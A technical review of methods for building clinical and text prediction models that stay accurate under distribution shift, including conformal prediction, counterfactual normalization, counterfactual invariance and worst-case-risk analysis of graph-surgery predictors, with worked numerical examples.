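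Weighting is the better choice if the features are images, text or long lists of correlated measurements and the mutable variable has only a few values. Fitting the factors makes more sense if there are few features and their mechanisms are well understood, or if the mutable variable is continuous, since weighting would then require estimating a full probability density. It also works better when overlap is poor, but only by extrapolating, and the source data cannot be used to check the extrapolation.

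Bhattacharya and colleagues estimate average treatment effects with an estimator that combines two sets of models and remains correct if either set is right. But it estimates the average outcome in a population, and a diagnostic model must output a probability for each patient.

### Prediction intervals

A stable predictor can still have unreliable error bars. Conformal prediction, a popular way to produce them, measures a model's errors on held-out calibration cases and makes the error bars wide enough to cover, say, 90% of those cases. They will then cover the same share of new cases if those cases come from the same distribution, but may cover a different share after the distribution shifts.

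Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms*, uses a stable mechanism to adapt the intervals. In the paper's example, cheap air pollution sensors stand in for an accurate reference instrument. The distribution of sensor readings given the pollution level and weather must be the same in every environment, but the pollution levels and weather may change. This is a form of target shift, and the stable factor plays the same role as P(C | Y, A) in the aspirin graph. Unlike graph surgery, the method needs sensor readings and weather data from the new environment, but no reference measurements.

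The method looks for the distribution of pollution that would produce the new readings. If a sensor shows twice the pollution level plus noise, and the new readings average 2, the average level must be 1. This works only if different pollution distributions produce different distributions of readings. The method then weights each calibration case by the ratio of the new pollution distribution to the old one. With the true weights, the intervals cover at least 90% of new cases on average. With estimated weights, the guarantee falls by up to the total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event) between the real new distribution and the one the weights imply. The simpler intervals used in the experiments can lose a little more coverage if one case has much of the weight.

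In a simulation that met the assumption, the method covered 90.0% of cases. Weighting by the inputs alone covered 84.6%, with intervals of the same average length. But a weak sensor makes the correction unreliable. In one calculation with 2,000 new readings, estimating both the mean and the variance of the outcome reduced coverage to 83.9%, and no amount of extra calibration data would have restored it. Coverage fell by the same amount even when nothing had shifted.

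Choi also tested the method on 7,344 hourly air-quality records. Under an artificial shift that preserved the sensor mechanism, coverage was 90.1%, against 88.5% for input-based weights, though its intervals were longer. Coverage was much lower under real shifts over time. From spring to autumn, the adapted intervals covered 70.8% of cases, against 75.1% without adaptation. From one year to the next, they covered 49.1%, against 43.7% without adaptation. The sensors may have drifted, or the four weather categories may have been too coarse, but the cause can't be determined from the data. Matching the new readings could not have revealed the problem, because a changed sensor and a changed pollution level can produce identical readings. Calibrating on reference measurements from the new period raised coverage to 89.9% for the seasonal shift and 88.6% for the yearly one.

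## Removing shift-prone pathways with counterfactual variables

Counterfactual normalization, a 2018 method by Subbaswamy and Saria, adjusts the features so that an ordinary classifier can train on them. Graph surgery instead leaves the features unchanged and changes the distribution that the model learns.

Their main example is a hospital that screens for meningitis (Y). Meningitis can cause a dangerous drop in blood pressure (B), but beta blockers (C) also lower blood pressure. Smoking (D), which is not in the data, raises the risk of meningitis and causes the heart disease for which doctors prescribe beta blockers. The arrows are D → Y, D → C, Y → B and C → B, the same shape as the aspirin graph. The mechanism of C shifts because hospitals prescribe beta blockers differently.

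### Finding the features to drop

The method starts with all recorded features and removes any that are connected to the target by an unstable path. In the 2018 definition, a path is unstable if it runs through a hidden confounder or through a variable that determines which patients enter the training data. This definition is cautious, because some hidden confounders have the same influence everywhere. The method checks only active paths, meaning those that the features in the model leave open.

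The first algorithm looks at active paths from the target in order of length. Whenever it finds an unstable one, it drops the feature at the far end and labels that feature "vulnerable". In the meningitis graph it proceeds as follows:

1. At length one, the only path is Y → B, which is stable.
2. At length two, Y ← D → C is unstable, so the algorithm drops C.
3. At length three, Y ← D → C → B is now open, because C is no longer in the model to block it. The algorithm drops B.

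No features are left. Blood pressure became vulnerable only when beta blockers were removed from the model, so the algorithm has to recheck the paths after each removal. Subbaswamy and Saria prove that when the algorithm finishes, no unstable path to the remaining features is active.

### Node-splitting

Blood pressure depends on the prescribing policy only through the beta blockers, which are in the data. If the modeler can subtract their effect, the adjusted blood pressure still helps predict meningitis but no longer depends on the policy.

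The second algorithm, node-splitting, represents this subtraction in the graph. It adds a new variable, B(C = ∅), the blood pressure the patient would have had without beta blockers. All the causes of B other than C now point at the new variable, and the new variable points at B. The meningitis graph becomes

Y → B(C = ∅) → B ← C ← D → Y

Measured blood pressure is now a collider between the adjusted value and the beta blockers. Because the model uses only the adjusted value, the collider blocks the path through prescribing, while the direct path from meningitis remains open.

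The third algorithm decides which vulnerable features to restore. It considers effects before their causes, and treats each feature in one of these ways:

- If no stable path to the target is active, leave the feature out.
- If no unstable path is active any longer, put the feature back unchanged.
- If every active unstable path enters the feature through one of its recorded direct causes, split the node and add the adjusted version.
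- Otherwise, leave the feature out.

In the meningitis graph, it adds B(C = ∅) and leaves C out. In a larger version of the example, the data also include age and heart disease, and hospitals differ in how smoking relates to heart disease. The first algorithm keeps only age. The third then adds back blood pressure, adjusted for heart disease and treatment, so the final model uses age and this adjusted blood pressure.

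### When the adjustment is impossible

Node-splitting can remove only influences that reach a feature through its causes. Suppose the training data contain only admitted patients, and staff admit people who have either low blood pressure or signs of meningitis. Admission is then a common effect of blood pressure (B) and meningitis (Y), so restricting the data to admitted patients opens a path between them. This path is unstable if admission policy differs between hospitals. Subtracting the influence of a cause of blood pressure does not close the path, because the path runs through one of blood pressure's effects.

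The causes whose effects are subtracted must also be in the data, and the modeler must be able to estimate those effects. If an unrecorded illness both lowers blood pressure and makes doctors avoid beta blockers, a regression will mix the illness's effect into its estimate of the drug's effect. Finally, the shift must be in who gets the drug and not in the drug's effect, because the model subtracts the effect it learned from the old hospital's data.

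### A linear example

Let the four variables be numbers, with independent noise terms of mean zero and variance one:

D = noise

Y = D + noise

C = wD + noise

B = Y + 0.5C + noise

Only w, the influence of the hidden variable on treatment, differs between hospitals. At the source hospital, w = 2.

The modeler first regresses B on both of its causes, Y and C, and finds a coefficient of 0.5 for C. This step uses the target, Y, which is in the training data. Regressing B on C alone would give a coefficient of 0.9, because patients with a high C also tend to have a high Y.

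The adjusted feature is B − 0.5C, which equals Y plus noise. The best prediction from it is ⅔(B − 0.5C), with a mean squared error (MSE) of 0.667. Since w does not appear in the adjusted feature, the error is the same at every hospital. The only stable choice among the original features is to use none, which would give an error of 2.

An ordinary regression of Y on C and B at the source hospital gives the prediction (6B − C)/11. Its error at a hospital with some other value of w is

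MSE = ((5 − 2w)² + 65) / 121

The last column of the table shows the lowest error that any model using C and B could reach at each hospital if trained on that hospital's own data.

| w | Regression trained at w = 2 | Adjusted feature | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.612 | 0.667 | 0.514 |
| 2 | 0.545 | 0.667 | 0.545 |
| 0 | 0.744 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| −2 | 1.207 | 0.667 | 0.545 |

The ordinary regression is more accurate only if w is between about 0.52 and 4.48. Outside this interval, its error grows with the square of w. At w = 0, treatment carries no information about the hidden variable, and no model can be more accurate than one that uses the adjusted feature.

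Subbaswamy and Saria ran a similar simulation, with a training value of 2 and 100 test values from −3 to 7, and found the same pattern. In an early version of the 2022 paper, Subbaswamy and colleagues proved that in linear models with Gaussian noise, a stable predictor has the same error in every environment.

That guarantee requires the target's own mechanism to stay the same. If the variance of D rises from 1 to 4, perhaps because the new population is more varied, the error of the adjusted model rises to 1.0. The 2018 definition of an unstable path allows the distribution of a hidden confounder to change, but closing the path between C and Y does not prevent the distribution of Y itself from changing. The stability theorem in the 2022 paper adds the missing condition.

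The source data are also a poor guide to whether the adjustment is right. If the modeler subtracts 0.4C instead of 0.5C, the error falls to 0.60 at the source hospital but is 0.78 at w = −2. The incomplete adjustment leaves some information about the prescribing policy in the feature, which helps prediction at the source hospital.

Surgery gives the same predictor in this example. Its formula is P(Y) P(B | Y, C), and with these equations the resulting distribution has mean ⅔(B − 0.5C). But surgery does not require linear equations, because P(B | Y, C) can have any form.

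### The 2018 experiments

The first test of counterfactual normalization with a yes-or-no diagnosis used two simulated hospitals. A hidden risk factor affected both the target disease and a chronic condition. The chronic condition influenced when patients had last received treatment, and the effect of treatment on blood pressure wore off over time. At the first hospital the chronic condition and the disease tended to occur together, while at the second they tended not to. The three models were logistic regressions, which Subbaswamy and Saria trained on 1,600 patients from the first hospital and scored by AUROC:

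| Features | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure, treatment time, chronic condition | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Adjusted blood pressure | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| All of these | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The adjusted model's result follows from the design, in which the disease lowered blood pressure by 0.5 units and the remaining noise had a standard deviation of 0.2. These values imply an AUROC of about 0.96 at any hospital. The baseline's score is more surprising, because a model with all the original features should do at least as well as the adjusted model at the first hospital. Presumably the baseline fell short because a logistic regression on the raw treatment time cannot represent an effect that wears off exponentially. Some of normalization's advantage in this test therefore comes from using the right equation for blood pressure rather than from stability.

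Subbaswamy and Saria then added random noise to the true adjusted values, with standard deviations from 0.05 to 1. At the second hospital, the adjusted model did better than a model that also used the vulnerable features when there was little noise, but worse when there was a lot. By the same calculation as before, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 lowers the adjusted model's AUROC to 0.89, and a standard deviation of 1 lowers it to 0.64. Bad estimates of the counterfactual destroy the stable information in blood pressure along with the unstable information, and a model with no other source of the stable information cannot recover it.

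The test on real patients concerned sepsis that affects the blood. Of 27,633 patients with a measurement of clotting tendency (INR), 388 had this kind of sepsis. Several treatments, including anticoagulants and plasma transfusions, also change INR. To create a shift, Subbaswamy and Saria set aside a third of the patients as an unbiased test set. From the rest, they removed 90% of the treated patients without sepsis. This multiplied the odds of sepsis among treated patients by about ten, so treatment became a strong but misleading sign of sepsis.

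They fitted an additive equation for INR and subtracted the estimated effects of treatments, chronic conditions and age. Because there were few sepsis cases, they used strong priors for the direction and rough size of most effects, such as anticoagulants raising INR. They removed patients based only on treatment and sepsis, which are both in the equation, so the removal did not distort the estimated effects.

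They scored the models by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is sensitive to false alarms when a disease is rare. These are averages over 100 repetitions:

| Features | Biased data | Unbiased data |
|---|---|---|
| INR, treatments, conditions, age | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Adjusted INR, conditions, age | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Adjusted INR, original INR, conditions, age | 0.45 | 0.24 |

The adjusted model's AUPRC fell less and was the highest on the unbiased data. Sepsis was rarer in the unbiased data (1.4% of patients against 2%), and AUPRC tends to fall with prevalence, so some of the decline in every row is unrelated to instability. The adjusted model's AUROC was 0.96 on both datasets, while the baseline's fell from 0.98 to 0.95.

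The last row shows the risk of adding adjusted features to an existing model without removing the originals. The model's feature list omits the treatments, but the difference between original and adjusted INR reveals them, and the model did no better than the baseline.

### Which edges each method removes

In their 2022 three-level hierarchy, Subbaswamy and colleagues marked individual edges as unstable instead of marking whole variables as mutable. If a variable's entire mechanism may shift, every edge into it is unstable. But sometimes only one of a variable's causes acts differently in different places.

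Suppose that X is the number of tests that staff order, Y is a disease, and unrecorded frailty affects both. Staff respond to signs of the disease more strongly in some hospitals than in others, but they respond to frailty in the same way everywhere. The edge Y → X is therefore unstable, while the hidden link X ↔ Y is stable. Feature Z depends on both X and Y, and feature V also helps to predict the disease. This is the graph in which surgery was wasteful. Conditioning, the first level, can use only V. Intervening, the second level, also recovers the information in Z, but do(X) deletes the stable link through frailty along with the unstable edge.

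The third level uses the counterfactual X(Y = 0), the number of tests that staff would have ordered if the patient had not had the disease. This removes only the path Y → X. The number still reflects frailty, which is evidence about the disease. Suppose Y and X(Y = 0) each equal frailty plus independent noise, and frailty and both noise terms have variance one. Knowing X(Y = 0) then reduces the squared error in predicting Y from 2 to 1.5.

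Nobody can calculate X(Y = 0) for a new patient, because that requires subtracting the effect of the disease on testing. This effect depends on whether the patient has the disease and how strongly staff at the new hospital respond to it, and both are unknown. The 2018 algorithms avoid this problem by subtracting only the influence of recorded features. In the meningitis graph, they cut the stable edge C → B, whose strength the modeler can learn, instead of the unstable edge D → C. The 2022 example is therefore better evidence that useful stable information exists than that a model can extract it.

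Every stable conditional distribution equals some stable interventional distribution, and every stable interventional distribution equals some stable counterfactual one, so if no stable counterfactual distribution exists, nothing at the lower levels can be stable either. Subbaswamy and colleagues leave open the problem of designing an algorithm that always finds a stable counterfactual distribution when one exists. Their weighting method for training against the worst environment also belongs to the third level, because it replaces a shifting mechanism with a chosen one.

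### What counterfactual variables require

The 2018 method requires additive mechanisms, though later papers describe it as requiring linear ones. The treatment effect that wore off exponentially, for example, was nonlinear. The causes of the adjusted feature must not interact. Suppose that a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points in patients without meningitis and by 20 in patients with it. A treated patient with a pressure of 90 would have had a pressure of either 100 or 110 without the drug, depending on the diagnosis that the model is supposed to predict. Surgery can handle this case because P(B | Y, C) can include the interaction.

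Changing the scale sometimes helps. If the drug lowers everyone's pressure by 10%, then the untreated value is 100 regardless of the diagnosis, and taking logarithms makes the effects additive.

Weaker conditions than additivity can also determine a counterfactual. According to *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023), it is enough that the outcome is a single continuous number that always rises, or always falls, with its noise term. A patient then keeps the same rank among patients with the same causes. For example, a treated patient whose blood pressure is higher than that of 30% of comparable treated patients would, if untreated, have higher blood pressure than 30% of comparable untreated patients. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023) extends this kind of result to some cases with hidden confounding, if the data include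 a variable that influences the treatment but is independent of the hidden background. Neither result removes the difficulty for prediction when the target is one of the causes, because finding comparable patients then requires knowing the diagnosis.

Without assumptions of this kind, even a perfect experiment may not determine what would have happened to an individual. In the aspirin example, 90% of cancer patients have chest pain without aspirin and 60% have it with aspirin. If aspirin never causes pain, the probability that a cancer patient who is on aspirin and has no pain would have had pain without it is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. If aspirin relieves pain in some patients and causes it in others, that probability can be as high as 1. A randomized trial could not distinguish these cases, because it would only confirm the 90% and 60% rates.

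Subbaswamy and colleagues describe a choice between making strong assumptions about the equations and using counterfactuals that no experiment can test. However, researchers can sample some counterfactual distributions directly. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) discusses experiments that change the value one mechanism receives while others still receive the original. For instance, a researcher could show one reviewer an altered name on a job application and another the real name. This does not help with the aspirin patient, because the question concerns two versions of the same person's pain.

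### Counterfactual invariance

A related idea puts the requirement on the predictor instead of the features. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from a common way of testing language software, in which the tester changes an irrelevant detail of a text and checks whether the prediction changes. Let X be the text and N the detail that should not matter, and write X(n) for the text as it would have been if N had been n. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to N if

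f(X(n)) = f(X(n′))

for all values n and n′. For example, a model that infers a star rating from a film review should not change its answer when "Adam Sandler" becomes "Hugh Grant".

The prediction from B − 0.5C is counterfactually invariant to C, because a different treatment would have changed B by exactly the amount the formula subtracts. But a stable predictor need not be counterfactually invariant. In the aspirin example, the surgery estimator gives a patient with chest pain a cancer probability of 0.667 with aspirin and 0.500 without. The prediction therefore changes with aspirin even for a patient whose pain would have been the same either way. It should change, because pain that persists despite aspirin is stronger evidence of cancer.

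In most datasets, nobody observes the same text under two values of N. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive a pattern of statistical independence that every invariant predictor must satisfy, and that ordinary data can test. The pattern depends on the direction of causation:

- If the label causes the text, as when a reviewer writes to explain a rating, the prediction must be independent of N among texts with the same label.
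- If the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and a hidden confounder links N to the label, the prediction must be independent of N overall.
- If the text causes the label and the association with N comes only from how the sample was selected, the first pattern applies again, provided that the association is purely spurious.

The training objective for such a model penalizes differences between the distributions of predictions at different values of N, either overall or within each label. This method needs data from only one environment and doesn't need a complete causal graph, but N must be in the training data and the modeler must know which way the causation runs.

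They tested the penalties on Amazon clothing reviews, using the language model BERT. In one experiment, they altered the words "the" and "a" to carry a misleading clue about the rating. When they trained the model with the penalty that matched the causal direction, reversing the clue changed only 1.4% of its predicted labels. With the other penalty, the lowest figure was 2.8%, and accuracy fell much more. On unaltered reviews, the mismatched penalty made one model more sensitive to changes in the text than it had been with no penalty.

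They also prove that the best invariant predictor in the training data remains the best invariant predictor after a shift, under conditions that include unchanged label proportions. A predictor that isn't invariant can sometimes do better, because an invariant one has to ignore any part of the text that N affects, even a part that is useful everywhere.

### Independence is weaker than invariance

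Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that a model can satisfy the independence pattern without being invariant. For example, suppose N is the result of a fair coin toss, and a model outputs 1 if N differs from the result of a second, hidden toss and 0 if they match. The output is 1 half the time whatever N is, so it passes the test of independence. But changing N always changes the output. Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that no set of independence tests limits how often changing N changes a model's output.

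They also prove that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant predictor can use only features that N does not affect. If N affects every feature, the predictor must be constant. In the aspirin example, some patients have pain with or without aspirin, some only without it, and some not at all. A predictor that never changes with aspirin must give the same answer for all four combinations of aspirin and pain, so it can do no better than predicting the base rate, which is much less accurate than surgery. The linear example is not limited in this way because its variables are continuous and its effects additive, so C's effects on the two features cancel out in a combination of them.

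The modeler can close the gap by producing the counterfactual inputs, which is sometimes possible with text. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender, and labeled each pair by whether the difference matters for a correct answer. Where it does not, they trained a language model to answer both prompts equally well, as measured by a separate scoring model. Because its scores may favor one group, in one version they rewrote the two answers to refer to the same person before comparing them under the same prompt. They found that ordinary reinforcement learning raised the overall quality of answers but widened the differences between groups, while their methods narrowed those differences and preserved quality.

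### Provenance shift and DeconDTN

Matched pairs are not an option for many medical problems, because it is hard to rewrite a clinical note as it would have read at another hospital. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) study one such problem, which they call provenance shift. A developer trains one model on notes from several sources, and the share of positive cases at each source later changes. For example, a site may collect notes mainly from patients with suspected drug problems and then switch to ordinary admissions. A model that has learned to associate the site's writing style with drug abuse will overestimate drug abuse there. Tan and colleagues prove that a counterfactually invariant predictor has the same expected loss before and after the shift, under assumptions similar to those of Veitch and colleagues. In practice they aim for the independence pattern, in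 which the prediction is independent of the source among notes with the same label.

Their software creates such shifts artificially and compares methods for handling them. In the training data, positive cases were about four times as common at one source as at the other, and in the main test this was reversed. The table shows accuracy in whichever combination of source and label the model handled worst:

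| Method | Drug abuse | Hospital mortality | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Penalty on differences between sources (MMD) | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Data augmentation with balanced sampling (LISA) | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Repeating cases from the rarer groups | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Discarding cases from the commoner groups | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

The penalty uses the same distance measure as Veitch and colleagues' penalty, and it barely improved on ordinary training. LISA had the highest average of the 15 more elaborate methods in the comparison, but the two simple forms of resampling did better. Resampling requires no counterfactuals and makes source and label independent in the training data, as inverse probability weights do for a graph surgery predictor.

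The size of the shift predicted how well models coped with the reversal, but their performance on data like the training data did not. In the three datasets, a straight line relating worst-group accuracy to the strength of the association between source and label explained 86%, 94% and 97% of the variation. Tan and colleagues suggest fitting this line before deployment and then monitoring the association in incoming data.

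The comparison covers only two sources, two labels and one direction of shift, with equal numbers of examples from each source and with each label overall. Resampling becomes harder with many sources, because the rarest combination of source and label limits how much data the model can use. Even in this simple setting, the best methods for predicting mortality were right less than half the time in their worst group.

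## Choosing among stable predictors by worst-case error

The search for a surgery predictor often finds several stable candidates, and the 2019 procedure returns the one with the lowest loss on held-out source data. That loss measures accuracy only at the source hospital. A developer who doesn't know where the model will be used may care more about its worst-case risk, the largest expected loss over all environments the selection diagram allows.

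In the aspirin example, the worst case is easy to find. Doctors decide on aspirin by smoking status, so the worst hospital gives each group whichever treatment makes the predictions less accurate. For the surgery predictor that uses chest pain, the average squared error among smokers is 0.184 with aspirin and 0.172 without it. Among nonsmokers it is 0.090 with aspirin and 0.100 without it. The worst hospital therefore gives aspirin to every smoker and to no nonsmoker, and the Brier score there is (0.184 + 0.100) / 2 = 0.142. The same steps give the worst case for the other candidates:

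| Candidate | Source hospital | Worst hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery, using chest pain | 0.140 | 0.142 |
| Surgery, also intervening on cancer | 0.173 | 0.176 |
| Base rate | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

Ranking the candidates on the source data gives the correct order here, and the top candidate, surgery, is close to the best possible. Its worst-case risk is 0.142. No model that uses aspirin and chest pain can have a worst-case risk below 0.137, because that is the lowest risk such a model can reach at a hospital that gives everybody aspirin, where aspirin carries no information about smoking.

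### What the 2019 theorems promise

Subbaswamy and colleagues proved three optimality theorems for graph surgery in 2019, but the meaning of "optimal" varies among them. Theorems 3 and 4 concern a numerical target and squared error. They compare the full surgery predictor, which conditions on every non-mutable feature, with all continuous functions of the features, stable or not, and "optimal" means having the smallest worst-case risk.

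Theorem 3 applies if the interventional distribution equals an ordinary conditional distribution P(Y | Z) for some set of features Z. For any hospital, the proof constructs a second one where Y and Z have the same joint distribution but the remaining features add no information about Y. The surgery predictor has the same error at both hospitals, and no other predictor has lower error at the second.

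Theorem 4 states the same conclusion for cases where the interventional distribution does not depend on the value of M. The main example is the front-door graph, where the surgery predictor for kidney damage uses only the level of the drug in the blood. But the theorem is not true in general, and changing the numbers in the kidney example gives a counterexample.

Suppose that one patient in ten is frail. With a low blood level, every frail patient has kidney damage and nobody else does. With a high level, half of all patients have it, frail or not. As before, the level is high in 90% of patients with a prescription and 10% of those without. Surgery then predicts a risk of 0.1 for a low level and 0.5 for a high one. At a hospital that prescribes the drug to everyone except frail patients, its Brier score is

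0.1 × (0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.25) + 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.01) = 0.279

A model that always returns 0.5 has a risk of 0.25 at every hospital, so surgery does not have the smallest worst-case risk. (Adding a little random noise would make the variables continuous, as the theorem requires, without changing the comparison.) The proof's last step wrongly assumes that patients with a given blood level have kidney damage at the rate that surgery predicts. At this hospital, half of the patients with a low level have kidney damage, but surgery predicts a tenth. The conclusion does hold in the front-door graph if frailty adds the same amount to the outcome at every blood level, because the error then doesn't depend on who gets the drug.

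According to Theorem 5, the surgery estimator is optimal among all stable conditional and interventional distributions. The proof is that the search examines all of these distributions and returns the one with the lowest loss on source data. The theorem therefore does not concern worst-case error.

### A better predictor outside the search

In 2022, Subbaswamy and colleagues showed that interventional predictors do not always have the smallest worst-case risk. They adapted their counterexample from *Robust Causal Domain Adaptation in a Simple Diagnostic Setting* (van Ommen, 2019), which simplifies the aspirin graph by letting the disease influence the treatment directly instead of through smoking. The arrows are Y → M, Y → Z and M → Z, and only the mechanism of M shifts. All three variables are 0 or 1, and the probabilities are chosen for easy arithmetic, not medical realism. Y is 1 with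 probability 1/2. Z is 1 with probability 1/2 if Y and M are equal, and always 1 if they differ.

Observing Z = 0 therefore reveals that Y equals M, and the only uncertain cases are those with Z = 1. For these, surgery gives

P(Y = M | Z = 1, do(M)) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3

In cases where Y equals M, the prediction is perfect half of the time and otherwise has a squared error of (2/3)², for an average of 2/9. In cases where they differ, the squared error is (1/3)² = 1/9. If a is the share of cases in which Y equals M, the Brier score is

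2a/9 + (1 − a)/9 = (1 + a)/9

The worst hospital has M equal to Y in every case, and the score there is 2/9 = 0.222.

If 1/3 is replaced by another probability p, the average error becomes (1 − p)²/2 when Y equals M and p² when they differ. Raising p lowers the first and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. This happens at p = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414, where both are 0.172, so the new predictor's average error is 0.172 at every hospital.

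No predictor can have a smaller worst-case risk. At a hospital where a is 0.586 for both values of Y, the true probability that Y equals M when Z is 1 is 0.414, so any other predictor has a risk of at least 0.172 there. More generally, a predictor has the smallest possible worst-case risk if it is the best possible in one environment and has the same risk in all of them.

| Share with M = Y | Surgery | p = 0.414 | Best possible at that hospital |
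|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.172 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.172 | 0.167 |
| 0.586 | 0.176 | 0.172 | 0.172 |
| 0.667 | 0.185 | 0.172 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.222 | 0.172 | 0 |

Surgery is still the more accurate predictor when a is below about 0.54, and its average score is slightly better (0.167 against 0.172) if all values of a are equally likely. A developer who picks the second predictor gives up some accuracy to reduce the worst-case error.

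In this example, the search excludes the better predictor because it is not the kind of interventional distribution that the search considers. Choosing candidates by source loss does not cause the problem, because the alternative to surgery with Z is the base rate, which scores 0.25 everywhere, and the same candidate therefore has the lowest source loss and the lowest worst-case loss.

### The least favorable environment

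The hospital with a = 0.586 is the least favorable environment, the one whose best possible predictor has the highest error. Subbaswamy and colleagues describe the problem as a game in which the modeler chooses a training environment and an opponent then chooses the test environment. Using a 2004 theorem by Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid, they show that for classification with a bounded loss, training in the least favorable environment produces the predictor with the smallest worst-case risk.

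Van Ommen points out that the least favorable hospital depends on a trade-off between how hard the uncertain cases are and how many there are, because changing a changes both. In the example, the uncertain cases are hardest at a = 2/3, where the chance that Y equals M is exactly 1/2 when Z is 1. Z is 1 in 66.7% of cases there, so the score is 0.667 × 0.25 = 0.167. At a = 0.586, the uncertain cases are slightly easier but make up 70.7% of the total, so the score is higher, at 0.707 × 0.243 = 0.172.

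This also explains why surgery falls short. As the weighting method showed, surgery gives the same predictions as training at a hospital that sets M by coin toss (here, a = 0.5). In some graphs that hospital is also the least favorable one, but it doesn't have to be.

The least favorable environment also depends on the loss function. Van Ommen solved the example for the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true outcome. The least favorable hospital then has a = 0.553, and the best predictor uses p = 0.382. That predictor has a worst-case risk of 0.191 under the Brier score, compared with 0.172 for the predictor that is best under that score. A developer therefore has to choose the loss before looking for the safest predictor, whereas the formula for a given surgery predictor is the same for every loss.

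### Training against the worst environment

In realistic problems nobody can solve for the least favorable environment by hand. Subbaswamy and colleagues propose to find it by alternating training. They imitate a hypothetical hospital by weighting the source data, with weights

Q(M | parents of M) / P(M | parents of M)

where P is the source hospital's mechanism and Q is the hypothetical one. Q can be a logistic regression whose coefficients describe, for example, how strongly staff respond to signs of disease. Each round of training has two steps:

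1. Change the coefficients of Q slightly, in the direction that raises the prediction model's weighted loss.
2. Change the prediction model slightly, in the direction that lowers its weighted loss.

After many rounds, the procedure returns the average of the prediction model's parameters over all of them.

The small steps and the averaging are necessary because full corrections would cycle. In the example above, the worst hospital for the surgery predictor is one where M always equals Y. The best predictor for that hospital assigns probability 1 to Y equalling M, so its worst hospital is one where they always differ. The best predictor for this second hospital assigns probability 1 to Y differing from M, and its worst hospital is the first one again.

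Subbaswamy and colleagues call the procedure only a starting point, because this kind of training can fail to converge. In their experiment on laboratory tests, the result was very sensitive to the step size, and they started training from the surgery model's parameters. Like any weighting method, the procedure also requires overlap, and it covers only mechanisms that the chosen form of Q can represent.

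### When using less information is safer

*Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) shows that source loss is not a good way to choose among surgery predictors, a question the 2022 counterexample left open. A surgery predictor that uses all the stable features can have a higher worst-case risk than one that leaves some out. The example in the paper's appendix contains an arithmetic error, since it gives a value of 994 for a quantity that cannot exceed 1, but different numbers on the same three-variable graph confirm the claim.

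Suppose 10% of patients have a disease (Y), and staff choose one of two scanners (M) to scan each patient, which gives a result (Z). The good scanner (M = 1) detects every case and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy patients. The old scanner's results are unrelated to the disease. Staff choose the scanner partly by how ill the patient looks, and hospitals differ in how they do this.

For patients on the old scanner, surgery predicts the base rate, 0.1. For patients on the good scanner, it predicts 0 after a negative result and 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.526 after a positive one. Its average squared errors are:

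| | Old scanner | Good scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 0.810 | 0.224 |
| Healthy | 0.010 | 0.028 |

The worst hospital scans every patient with the disease on the old scanner and every healthy patient on the good one. The Brier score there is 0.1 × 0.810 + 0.9 × 0.028 = 0.106. Predicting 0.1 for every patient, without looking at the scan, scores 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.090 at every hospital.

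If the source hospital chooses scanners by coin toss, surgery scores 0.069 there and the base rate still scores 0.090. The 2019 procedure would therefore choose surgery, even though its worst-case risk is higher. More source data would make the procedure more likely to make that choice.

Whether this matters in practice depends on how hospitals are likely to assign scanners. Surgery does worse than the base rate only if healthy patients get the good scanner more than 3.7 times as often as patients with the disease. Hardly any hospital would do this on purpose, but the selection diagram allows it, so a worst-case analysis includes it. A developer who can rule out such policies should keep the scan.

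A developer who can't rule them out still doesn't have to discard it. Suppose the model predicts 0.316 instead of 0.526 after a positive result on the good scanner, and otherwise makes the same predictions as surgery. The average error for healthy patients on the good scanner falls to 0.1 × 0.316² = 0.010, the same as on the old one, and the error for patients with the disease is 0.468. This predictor never does worse than predicting the base rate, and its average error at the coin-toss hospital is 0.073.

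No predictor can have a worst-case risk below 0.090, because the least favorable environment is a hospital that uses only the old scanner, whose scans are worthless. Such a hospital has no patients on the good scanner, so it does not determine what to predict for them. Several predictors therefore share the smallest worst-case risk, but some are much more useful than others.

### A graphical condition

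Liu and colleagues give a condition under which the full surgery predictor, which uses all the stable features, has the smallest worst-case risk. The condition is that Y has no arrow into any variable downstream of the mutable variables it directly affects. This condition fails in the scanner graph because the disease directly affects both the choice of scanner, which is mutable, and the scan result, which is downstream of that choice.

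They prove that the condition holds exactly when the "do" can be dropped, so that the full surgery predictor equals an ordinary conditional distribution. If the disease had no direct effect on the scan result, the result would carry no information about the disease once someone had set the scanner. The scanner and the scan result would then drop out of the formula, leaving a prediction from the other features alone. With the direct effect, the scan is informative, but interpreting it requires knowing which scanner produced it. Observing the scanner instead of setting it would make the prediction depend on the hospital's policy again.

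Because of this equivalence, the guarantee covers the full surgery predictor only where an ordinary stable feature set would give the same predictions. It does not apply where surgery recovers information that feature selection cannot, although the full predictor may still be the best surgery predictor. The condition also fails in van Ommen's example, but using Z still lowers the worst-case risk from 0.25 to 0.222.

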